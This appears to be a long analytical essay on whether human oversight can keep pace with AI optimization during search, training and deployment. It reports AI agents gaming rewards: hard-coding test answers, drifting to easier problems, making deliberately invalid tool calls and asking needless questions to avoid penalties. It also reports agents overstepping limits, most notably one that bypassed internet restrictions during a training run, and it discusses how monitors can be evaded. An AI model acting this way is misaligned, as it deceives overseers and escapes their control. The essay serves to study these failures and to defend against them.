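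Hedging suits slow human correctors because they can choose the setting before the search starts and don't have to react during it. But they need true scores for the sample. If the people who supply those scores also overlook readability, HedgeTune will choose the setting that works best according to their flawed scores. The setting may also fail on tasks unlike those in the sample. Both tests used another model's scores in place of human judgement.

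### When a model revises its own draft

Agents often improve one draft repeatedly instead of choosing among independent ones. Each version starts from the previous one, so the n-fold limit on best-of-n no longer applies, and small errors can build on each other.

An early experiment shows how this can happen when a model also supplies the score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, a language model in the role of judge gave each essay comments and marks out of ten, and the same model in the role of author rewrote it. They ran this once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, both long superseded. 23 human annotators also marked the essays using the same criteria. Three annotators read each version, and nobody read two versions of the same essay.

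GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. Over successive rounds, GPT-3.5 began to rate its own rewrites well above the annotators' marks, and in the last round the annotators' marks fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also inflated its marks, but the annotators' marks for its rewrites rose in the later rounds.

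A second copy of GPT-3.5 that judged each essay without seeing the earlier rounds gave marks that stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human marks also ceased to be statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the judge and the author to misread the criteria in the same way. This suggests that having a fresh copy of the model score the result could be a simple safeguard. But the fresh judge's marks did not influence the essays in the experiment. If they had, the author model might have found that judge's weaknesses too.

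The feedback can also be wrong from the start. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a method for training models to write code over several attempts and use it to study false test results. For each of 184 programming problems with four visible tests, they swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test it had failed and could revise its program, up to eight times. Hidden tests with the right answers measured how good the programs were.

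Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68.9% of the problems at the first attempt and 51.2% after eight revisions, although its results on unaltered problems improved with each round. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4% after one revision, then fluctuated because it tended to undo its mistakes as soon as it received a correct test result, and finished at 78.1%. Feedback within an episode can therefore ruin a good solution in one step and repair it in the next, without any training.

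Few of the models responded mainly by hard-coding the false answer. More often they reinterpreted the problem, as if correcting a misreading, and solved a different one, which Chen and colleagues call *semantic drifting*. For most models, this accounted for 40% to 70% of the failures the researchers examined. It is harder to spot than hard-coding because the new program looks like a legitimate solution to some problem.

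Training on examples of false feedback helped. One 8-billion-parameter model's score had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions, whereas the score of a version trained on such examples rose from 47.7% to 50.5%. The training slightly lowered the score on a separate set of problems, perhaps because it made the model more likely to reject correct feedback too. This fix also has to be made before the episode, through the slower process of training.

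### Visible tests and hidden tests

The most direct evidence about search in large coding tasks comes from SpecBench, in which Zhao and colleagues set agents 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from 1,500 lines for a reader of a common data format to 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. The agents receive a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. The *gap* is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. The hidden tests add no requirements to the specification, so a program that meets the specification should have no gap.

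Nearly all the agents came close to passing every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 28) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

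One search selected a memorised table of answers over a real compiler, which shows how selection produces gaps between visible and hidden test scores. The agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced the 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A person who saw both would have known at once to develop the compiler, but the search selected candidates only by their visible scores.

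Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often an agent built each feature separately, and the features failed when a test combined them. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records could not use columns that another part brought in. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it may show only that the agent couldn't build the whole system.

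They tried to separate the two explanations by adding visible tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had evidently been able to do better but had no reason to. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that those agents could not do better. The gap is best read as a measure of how much the score overstates the program's quality, and the agent's reason for falling short matters less to someone deciding whether to trust that score.

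Longer searches did not close the gap. In the worst tenth of runs it often widened, though a method that kept a single chain of revisions and returned its best version showed a flatter trend for typical runs. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. Between the 10th and the 100th step, the difference between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved in real use grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. Some of those gains may have been real, since making one component faster does not always speed up the whole system. Three of the four authors helped to develop one of the search methods they tested, but they reported an unfavourable result for it, since it was the method that chose the memorised table.

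### Do stronger models need less correction?

If more capable models exploit their objectives less, the problem may shrink even if humans correct them no faster. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, although even the best model had one. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment.

The evidence from false feedback is less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 26% of its initial score over eight revisions, while Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, lost about 10%. Training the Qwen model to write better code also raised its number of suspect revisions from 229 to 855. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because Chen and colleagues counted a revision only if the program also passed all the correct visible tests, which a model better at coding does more often. Still, a capable model that relies on its feedback can follow false feedback very effectively.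 Ability seems to help when the specification makes the aim clear and the tests merely check it poorly, but less when the model has only the faulty signal to go on.

### Setting the objective and the budget in advance

Before a search begins, people can take as much time as they want to look for omissions in the objective. A better set of tests can remove most of a gap, as in the database task, but it can also fail, as in the compiler task. The online shop could limit the length of fixes, which would rule out forty special cases, but the search would then favour short code whether or not anyone could read it.

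Holding back some tests, by contrast, leaves the objective unchanged and gives people an independent check on the result. The shop could set aside twenty orders that the agent never sees and run the winning fix on them. A large difference between the fix's pass rates on the visible and hidden tests would show that the search had gone wrong, but not how. The check weakens each time the agent tries again in response to the hidden results, because the search then begins to select for fixes that pass on the hidden orders too.

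A budget protects people even from faults they have not thought of. Suppose the agent proposes deleting old order records in one draft out of 10,000, and that such a draft always scores highest. With ten drafts, the chance that the search selects it is about 0.1%. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

So a hundredfold increase in the budget makes the dangerous plan almost a hundred times as likely. But a small budget also makes rare good ideas harder to find. The calculation applies only to independent drafts, and no similar guarantee exists for an agent that keeps revising one plan.

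### Following a search while it runs

A search can stop between two drafts as easily as training can stop between two updates. If the drafts are only text, pausing only causes a delay. People therefore don't need to think as fast as the model writes, as long as the harness pauses for them at agreed points, but they are still limited by how much they can read.

In Chen and colleagues' own training, four graphics processors took about 17 seconds per training example, each of which involved sixteen responses of up to 6,144 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). By the rule of thumb that four tokens make three words, that is at most about 74,000 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need about five hours to read them, roughly a thousand times as long as the machines took. Even if the responses averaged a quarter of the maximum length, the reader would need more than an hour, and checking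 code for faults is slower than reading prose.

Large coding tasks leave more time for human correction. Each step in SpecBench could last up to ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and a whole tree search typically took two to four hours. At that pace, a person could glance at every candidate but not study them all. Reviewing the genuine compiler alone would take about 20 hours at an assumed 400 lines an hour. But a glance would have been enough to see that the other candidate was a table of answers.

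Since people cannot read everything, developers may ask a model to do it. In the earlier study of 43 programs, Zhao and colleagues tested a *retrospection* step in which the agent checked the changes and scores in its search history for signs that it was exploiting the test. Any warning went into its later instructions. Without retrospection, 78.5% of the searches improved the visible measure but not the real one. The figure fell to 61.5% when each search step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, and to 59.1% when every improvement triggered one.

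The effect was unreliable. A 10% or 20% chance of review did not help, which is odd enough that luck may explain part of the benefit. On a second set of tasks, reviewing every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The agent's warnings also could not affect the selection, which was still based on the highest visible score. A checkpoint where someone can reject a candidate or change the score would test the idea better.

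The agent can also ask a person a question, as Claude Code already does fairly often on complex tasks. During a search, a good question reveals an omission before it does harm. The shop's agent might ask whether staff would accept one failed test in exchange for a much simpler fix. An agent that doesn't recognise the trade-off won't ask, so the harness could raise the question whenever two leading drafts have similar scores but differ greatly in length or in the files they change. Staff would then answer one question about what they want instead of reading twenty drafts.

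### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show why a plan scores well. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an incorrect test required a program to treat zero as a prime number. The model complied and explained in a comment that it had added a special case because of the feedback. Anyone who read the comment would have found the fault in seconds, but the score showed only that one more test had passed.

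A reviewer can also learn what to check by reading a model's reasoning. Someone who read Claude Mythos 5's early doubts about whether its internet connection was real could have checked the connection. Someone who saw only its later conclusion that it was in a simulation would have had less cause for concern.

Automated readers make this practical on a large scale. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort suspect revisions by type, and its labels matched theirs on 47 of 50 examples. This was easier than monitoring a live search, because they gave GPT-5 the original problem and the program before and after the change, and told it that the test was wrong. A monitor of a live search has to detect that something is wrong, often without knowing which part of the objective is at fault.

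Semantic drifting is hard to detect by reading a model's reasoning. A model that sincerely believes it misread the problem will explain its new solution honestly, so nothing in the explanation will look like cheating. Omissions are also hard to detect, because an agent that hasn't been told readable code matters has no reason to mention that it is giving up readability.

Training on this evidence could also destroy its value, as with the scanner for malicious code. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that a model may learn to keep signs of misbehavior out of its reasoning while still misbehaving. Reasoning is therefore most useful as evidence when developers leave it out of the training score, even though that means tolerating some objectionable reasoning.

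### Reviewing the plan before the agent acts

Correcting the search itself may seem unnecessary, because a plan changes nothing in the world until the agent carries it out. An agent could consider a million bad plans without doing harm, as long as a person rejected the one it finally proposed. On this view, people have to keep up only with the agent's actions, so the speed of its search doesn't matter.

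The argument is right about many cases. If the shop's agent proposes to delete old orders, a staff member can refuse in a few seconds, however many alternatives the agent considered. Reviewing a whole plan also has an advantage over approving single commands, because it shows what the commands are for. A request to open the test file looks harmless until the reviewer sees that the agent plans to copy fees from it into the checkout code.

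The argument assumes that the search has no effects until someone approves the plan. This assumption fails when a coding agent has to run its drafts to score them, because the agent then acts before anyone reviews the plan, even if the official procedure puts review first.

It also assumes that the reviewer can see more than the proxy score. Someone who receives a compiler with a 97% pass rate and has no time to open the file can only judge it by the same score that the search used. Zhao and colleagues give an example with more oversight, a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under what they call continuous human supervision. It passed all of a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. On their own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones, even though about half of the hidden tests came from the same well-known collection. Almost all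 the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that stores text in a variable meant for numbers.

The collection contained only valid programs, so it could never have revealed this. Even if the supervisors followed the work as closely as that description suggests, they were relying on a proxy that left out invalid programs, and their attention did not make up for that. Someone needed to ask what a compiler should do with bad input.

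In other cases the reviewer has the whole plan but cannot judge it. A fix with forty special rules may take longer to understand than to write from scratch. A short summary is easier to review, but the agent chooses what goes into it, and the fault may be in the details left out. The shop can refuse any plan that its staff can't follow. This keeps the shop safe but loses some good plans, much as MONA loses strategies that its overseer cannot foresee.

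The search can also work against the reviewer. If the score includes a prediction of what the reviewer will approve, the winning plan will often be one that looks better to the reviewer than it is, for the same reason that winning bidders overpay. Repeated submissions have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer catches nine bad plans out of ten, and the agent responds to each rejection with another bad plan. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such plans gets through is

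1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The reviewer's verdict has become part of the scoring, and the agent is searching for a plan that passes. Reviewers can limit this search by allowing few resubmissions and keeping rejected plans in view, so that they notice when the agent resubmits the same idea in a different form.

They can also ask to see more than the winning draft. Two or three good drafts that take different approaches are much less to read than twenty, and comparing them is easier than judging one plan alone. If the shop's staff had seen the clean fix with 49 passes beside the tangled one with 50, they would have noticed that their score didn't measure readability, and they could have added it before the next search.

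## Systems that learn, act and search at once

People can pause a training run, approve an action or reject a plan because training, acting and planning usually happen at separate times. In some systems they overlap. Training may continue while customers use the product, notes from one task may change how an agent handles the next, and an agent still in training may have tools that reach the internet. Correcting such a system depends on what it changes, what persists after the episode and who can halt it.

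### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trains its coding model Composer partly on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes this method, real-time reinforcement learning (RL). The account is Cursor's own and has no independent confirmation.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns these interactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new checkpoint. If the tests show no significant decline, the company ships the checkpoint to users, whose interactions provide the data for the next cycle. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints a day.

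Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company gives no margins of error, and none of these measures shows whether another programmer could understand the code.

A pause achieves less here than in an ordinary training run. Engineers can stop the updates at once, but the latest checkpoint stays in use, with any tricks it has learned, until they roll back to an earlier one. They also need to know how far back to go. If Cursor took three days to notice a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it could ship 14 checkpoints in that time.

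The tests before each release may miss a slow decline. Suppose they allow a drop of 0.5% from one checkpoint to the next, because changes that small look like noise. Fourteen such drops compound to about 6.8%, even though every checkpoint passed. Comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed version from a month earlier would reveal the decline, provided the tests measure the quality that is falling.

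### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. The model learned to make an invalid call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

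Composer also learned to exploit its reward by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward included no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

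This second trick complicates human correction, because an agent's questions normally help people discover what their objective leaves out. Here, training had taught the agent to ask questions as a way to avoid a bad score, so people could mistake an increase in questions for caution.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time RL increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any fault in how the company collects data and converts it into rewards. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object if they don't get it. Each attempted hack therefore helps the company find a fault to fix.

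Cursor's two cases only partially support this claim. Users presumably saw their tasks fail when Composer made broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their reactions never affected the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how staff discovered the trick, and they credit monitoring rather than complaints with exposing the needless questions.

Their argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt when an objective leaves something out. A programmer may accept a tangled fix and struggle with it six months later, long after training has rewarded it. People who don't use the editor, such as the online shop's customers, have no way to object.

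Still, real users can expose faults that don't appear in simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Customers' reactions show how the model behaves in real work, but customers have to deal with whatever goes wrong until the company corrects it.

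### When the user returns hours later

Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from users only every few hours, or less often. They expect this feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That could help reveal omissions, since someone who receives a whole checkout system is more likely to notice that it is unreadable than someone who approves one line of it.

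But with a five-hour cycle, slow feedback can concern a model that customers no longer use. If a user responds 12 hours after an agent starts work, Cursor may already have replaced that agent's checkpoint twice. Jackson and colleagues try to train on data from the current model, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor could lengthen the cycle to wait for these reactions, but a faulty checkpoint would then stay in use longer. If Cursor kept the five-hour cycle and used only feedback that arrived in time, the model would learn mostly from short tasks and less from long ones, in which an agent can do more damage unseen.

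Late feedback is also harder to trace to a cause. In its account of a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore returns to the faulty turn and inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools. The hint makes a valid call more likely, and Cursor trains the model towards the new probabilities for that turn only.

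This correction is precise, but it requires a person or program to identify which turn was wrong. If an agent deletes old order records on its fortieth turn and delivers a working checkout six hours later, its user may still give it a good review.

### Lessons that outlast the episode

An agent can also carry a trick from one task to the next without any training. After a task, it writes a lesson to a file, and the harness includes that file in the text the model reads for later tasks. The weights stay the same, but the lesson outlasts the episode, so the process isn't confined to in-context search.

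*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) compares two methods for revising the text that guides an agent. GEPA generates new versions of the agent's instructions and keeps those that score well. ACE, the paper's own method, keeps a "playbook" of short lessons, adds new ones without rewriting the old, and can track which entries helped or harmed accuracy. With either method, a fault in the score can affect which text is kept.

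Suppose the online shop's agent has a 5% chance in each task of discovering that it can look up the fifty expected delivery fees. Without memory, it uses the trick in about one task out of 20. If it writes the trick down and always reuses it, the expected number of affected tasks among the first 20 is

20 − (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰) ≈ 7.8

The agent cheats on about 81 of the first 100 tasks, up from five, because it has to discover the trick only once. It is no more inclined to cheat on any particular task.

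In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word. They left a file containing the answer where the agent could find it. Three models each played 20 runs of ten games, with full memory of the earlier games in the run. The models often needed several games to discover the file, but a model that had used it once was almost certain to use it again.

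Roth and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that hacking is "addictive", as they claim, because the model may already have been more inclined to cheat in runs that contain a hack. Wiping the memory after the first hack would show how much it contributes to later ones. The standard game instructions also didn't forbid reading other files. In separate single-game tests, forbidding hacks reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

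Memories can mislead an agent even when they don't describe a deliberate cheat. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. For example, a customer-service agent might find that refunds had earned good ratings and then offer refunds nobody had requested. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models chose actions that matched past success but harmed the interests of users or the business. They did this in none of the cases when the memories were removed. The result shows how strongly a misleading memory can steer an agent, but it doesn't measure how often agents acquire one, since the researchers wrote most of the histories by hand.

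Memories of ordinary work can also weaken a model's safeguards. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies over three rounds of standard programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can change more than their notes. They gave a personal assistant 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, medical records and bank details. The agent first worked through a series of everyday tasks, during which it could revise its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. To guide these revisions, it received feedback on whether it had completed a task, but never on whether it had done so safely. The researchers then froze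 the changes and tested whether the agent handled later tasks safely.

The agents that had revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, whereas unchanged copies failed none. This difference overstates the ordinary risk, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks that the revised agent would fail and the unchanged one would not. Across all the tasks tried in that search, the revised agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24%). Although these figures also come from a search for failures, and another language model judged the results, they suggest that the revisions add to the risk but don't account for all of it.

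The revisions also raised the agents' task completion rate on the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%, so an operator who tracked only task completion would want to keep the changes.

Where an agent stores a change affects how easily people can find it. Agents that revised their tools failed 56% of the safety tests, compared with 39% for those that revised their instructions and 37% for those that revised their memory procedures. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. A later task could expose those details even if the agent's reasoning looked harmless. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% after changes to tools.

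Text is otherwise easier to correct than weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that people can read a changed instruction, compare it with the old version and revert it. The change takes effect when the next task begins, so the harness can hold it until someone approves it.

But reading the text doesn't reveal all its effects. Wahi reports that after one change to a system's prompt, an automated judge passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%. The rate rose because the new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. A reviewer could easily have approved the new wording as a matter of style.

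Some bad lessons lower an agent's score, which gives people a reason to inspect the file. *Hippo* (2026) found that an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can perform worse than one with no memory, because it repeatedly retrieves misleading lessons. People have less reason to inspect the file when a lesson exploits a fault in the score, because the score then rises.

The user or operator can usually halt such an agent and clear its memory within minutes. This may be harder for the developer if thousands of customers' agents each keep their own notes. Rolling back the model would leave those notes in place, and the older model would read them at the start of its next task.

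### A training run that reached the internet

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as expected, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, and did not resume reinforcement learning or internal use of those models until 1 October, as Asianet Newsable reports.

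The agent was still in training, but its messages reached a real service, so it was also acting in deployment. Pausing the weight updates would not have stopped those messages. People had to halt the agent itself, and the time they had to do so depended on its actions rather than on the rate of gradient updates.

OpenAI has abandoned training that model, even though it says the reward already penalised the behaviour correctly. People therefore had no objective to revise on this point. A penalty can discourage a later attempt, but it can't recall a message the agent has already sent. OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

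These controls matter more because monitoring can fail. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the repairs.

### How an exploit spreads

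An exploit can pass through search, training and deployment in turn. Suppose the supplier of the shop's agent also retrains its model every five hours on customers' reactions. While comparing drafts, one agent discovers that stored fees pass every test, and its user accepts the fix. Training makes the trick slightly more likely, and the next checkpoint brings it to every customer. More users accept such fixes, and their reactions become data for the following checkpoint. If each cycle multiplies the odds of the trick by g, then

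odds after n cycles = starting odds × gⁿ

With a hypothetical g of 1.5, a trick that starts in 1% of attempts appears in 37% after ten cycles and 75% after fourteen. Fourteen cycles take just under three days. If the supplier retrained weekly, the trick would still appear in only 1% of attempts at that point.

Training also weakens a limit on search, which can only select from the drafts a model produces. If a model produces a plan once in a million drafts, choosing the best of 16 will almost never select it. But if training raises that plan's frequency to 1% and it always scores highest, the same search selects it about 15% of the time.

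A fast cycle also speeds up repair. Once staff correct the reward, a better checkpoint can reach customers within hours. But if the odds fall by the same factor of 1.5 per cycle, returning to 1% takes another fourteen cycles, so a rollback protects customers sooner.

There is some evidence that shortcuts pass between these speeds of optimization. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during both training and evaluation, coding agents copied solutions left in their environments, either by retrieving fixes from the project's version history or by recovering working code from leftover copies. The developers removed those sources and protected the test files from changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that repeated optimization can turn one such shortcut into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator can be made to reward. If developers fix only the original fault,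 the habit may then reappear in another form.

### Where one correction is enough

Removing the opportunity for a known trick can stop it at every speed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), researchers made the test environments harder to exploit, for instance by protecting the evaluation and restricting access to files. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). If the shop draws fresh orders for every test, search can no longer find a working table of fees, training has no successful use of the trick to reinforce, and an old note about the table's location is useless.

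Blocking only some ways of exploiting a reward may shift hacking to the others. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained a model on a reward with three kinds of exploitable fault. When the researchers blocked two of them, hacking concentrated on the third. When they switched to the true reward, the model largely stopped hacking, but it still scored about 0.73 on a direct test of its readiness to reason about exploits, compared with 0.15 for an honest baseline. Hacking later returned quickly, which the researchers see as consistent with that score. Good behaviour under a corrected reward is therefore weak evidence that the tendency to hack has gone.

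The following table applies these findings to a supplier whose agent keeps notes and learns from its customers.

| Correction | What it stops | Where the exploit can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing weight updates | Further reinforcement | The checkpoint customers are using, and the agents' notes |
| Rolling back the model | Tendencies learned since that checkpoint | Notes, stored training data and the faulty reward |
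| Clearing the notes | Reuse of a recorded trick | The weights, and new searches that rediscover it |
| Correcting the reward | Further reward for the trick | Notes, and tendencies the model has already learned |
| Removing the opportunity | The known trick, wherever it is stored | Other opportunities that the same tendency can exploit |

The supplier could protect customers by removing the opportunity for the trick and rolling back the model while staff worked on the reward. Before training resumed, staff would have to clear the affected notes and either discard or rescore the reactions to the faulty checkpoints. Otherwise the first update could start teaching the trick again, because the stored data would still show users accepting it.

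## Which speed sets the limit: four arguments

People who oversee a system that learns, acts and searches have limited time, so they need to know which of these processes they must keep up with. Paul Christiano said on the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization enters such a system in several places. Gradient descent optimizes the weights, the optimized weights may themselves do some optimizing, and developers often run the trained model inside an explicit search. Three of the four arguments are each for treating one speed as the limit, and the fourth is against choosing one.

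### Keeping pace with training

The argument that training speed sets the limit is attractive because one correction to a model's weights reaches every copy. The version below is a reconstruction, not any one researcher's stated view.

1. A deployed system exploits an omission only if training gave it a tendency to do so.
2. Engineers can halt training between any two updates, for as long as they need.
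3. During a halt, they can find the tendency and correct the objective that produced it.
4. Therefore people who keep pace with training need not keep pace with anything that happens later.

The pauses of 2026 support the second premise. The first is less secure, because a search can turn a rare draft into the usual result without any further training. A defender can count the rare draft as a tendency that training left in the model, but engineers would then have to find everything the model would ever write, however rarely, during a halt. If a model proposes deleting customer records in one draft out of 10,000, engineers could easily miss it, but customers' agents that write a billion drafts will produce about 100,000 such proposals.

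Training may also teach something other than what the engineers intended. Suppose they penalise the online shop's agent every time they catch it deleting records. The agent could learn not to delete records, or it could learn not to delete them when someone is likely to notice. Both lessons fit the training data, so the engineers could not work out which one the agent had learned by halting for longer to study the same data.

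Holden Karnofsky describes a version of this worry in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares expects powerful systems to pursue subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources. Developers will try to train them to avoid dangerous acts, but he thinks the systems will probably learn to avoid only acts that look dangerous to their overseers, and only when the overseers can penalise them. That restraint would end once a system could act without being caught. Karnofsky is more hopeful that other ways of training could produce systems powerful enough to help greatly with alignment research.

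Engineers can respond by giving the agent apparent opportunities to delete records unobserved. This would expose an agent that cannot tell a test from real work, but an agent that can tell the difference would pass. Deployed behaviour therefore depends partly on what the model can recognise, and may differ from behaviour in training even after updates stop. Keeping pace with training is not enough, but it is still necessary, because a fault that engineers could have removed during training will otherwise reach every user.

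### Keeping pace with deployed errors

A second argument starts from the harm itself.

1. An exploitation does harm only when the system affects the world.
2. No small number of the system's decisions matters much.
3. People can notice errors and train them away before they add up.
4. Therefore correction has to keep pace only with the rate at which deployed errors accumulate.

The first premise is hard to dispute if deployment includes every action that reaches a real system. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano defends the step from the second premise to the conclusion, but he assumes the second premise to isolate a research problem, not because he predicts it will hold. If no small set of decisions matters much, the main remaining problem is finding a good objective. He prefers this assumption because it is about the system's environment. Assuming instead that some part of the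 system works well could hide most of the difficulty in that part.

Christiano does not expect the assumption to hold in general. He told AXRP that deployed systems will "almost certainly" be able to fail so quickly that no guarantee about average behaviour could limit the harm. His example is a system that works well except that it starts trying to kill everyone once in a quadrillion decisions. If a million copies each made 100 decisions a second, they would reach a quadrillion decisions in about 116 days. Testers would need about three quadrillion independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure beforehand, and the first failure they saw would have to happen where it could do no harm.

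Low stakes do not guarantee safety either, because the third premise can fail on its own. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any large change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand what the pieces added up to. They would have years to respond but would not know they needed to. The online shop could lose its readable code this way, through a thousand small changes that each looked reasonable.

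### Catching a dangerous model in time

If a single decision can matter a great deal, people need to catch a dangerous model before it makes such a decision. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a way to do this for early *AGI* (artificial general intelligence). By this he means systems with the abilities of human experts in at least some key areas.

Developers would audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, using many largely independent methods, including examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and repeat these steps if they found a serious warning sign, so even a fault that appeared in deployment would lead to a correction in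 training.

Bowman bets that the warning signs will stop after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that a model without warning signs is then very likely to be aligned. He acknowledges that repeated testing makes the second bet riskier, because developers may end up selecting a model that evades the tests.

A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Let m be the chance that one attempt at training produces a dangerously misaligned model, and q the chance that such a model passes every test. If aligned models always pass, the share of passing models that are misaligned is

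mq / (mq + 1 − m)

With m at 50% and q at 1%, about 1% of passing models are misaligned. Raising m to 99% with the same tests raises that share to about 50%. The number of attempts does not affect the share if the attempts are independent and q stays the same. But many failed attempts suggest that m is high, and a repair that removes only the symptom raises q. Bowman thinks developers with an excellent full set of tests might repeat the loop thousands of times without much loss, but that with only two or three methods, even a handful of attempts could lead to failure.

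His case that detection is feasible relied on experience up to 2025, when he knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The incidents of 2026 do not refute that claim, but they show that detectable faults can still go uncaught for months.

The bumpers are meant to catch models that deceive, sabotage or seek power, not models whose objectives left something out. An agent that writes unreadable code because nobody asked for readable code might pass all of these audits, so developers would need to test for readability separately.

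### Getting the objective right before a search

The argument for in-context search gives people the least time of all. This version is a reconstruction too.

1. A search can select a plan whose outcome is far from anything people have seen.
2. The agent can carry out that plan, or an irreversible part of it, before anyone corrects it.
3. The objective stays fixed from the start of the search until the agent acts.
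4. Therefore the objective must be good enough beforehand that the highest-scoring plan is acceptable.

The second premise is false if someone who can judge the plan reviews it. Without such a reviewer, the argument depends on how hard it is to write a good enough objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, argues that this is hard for objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them.

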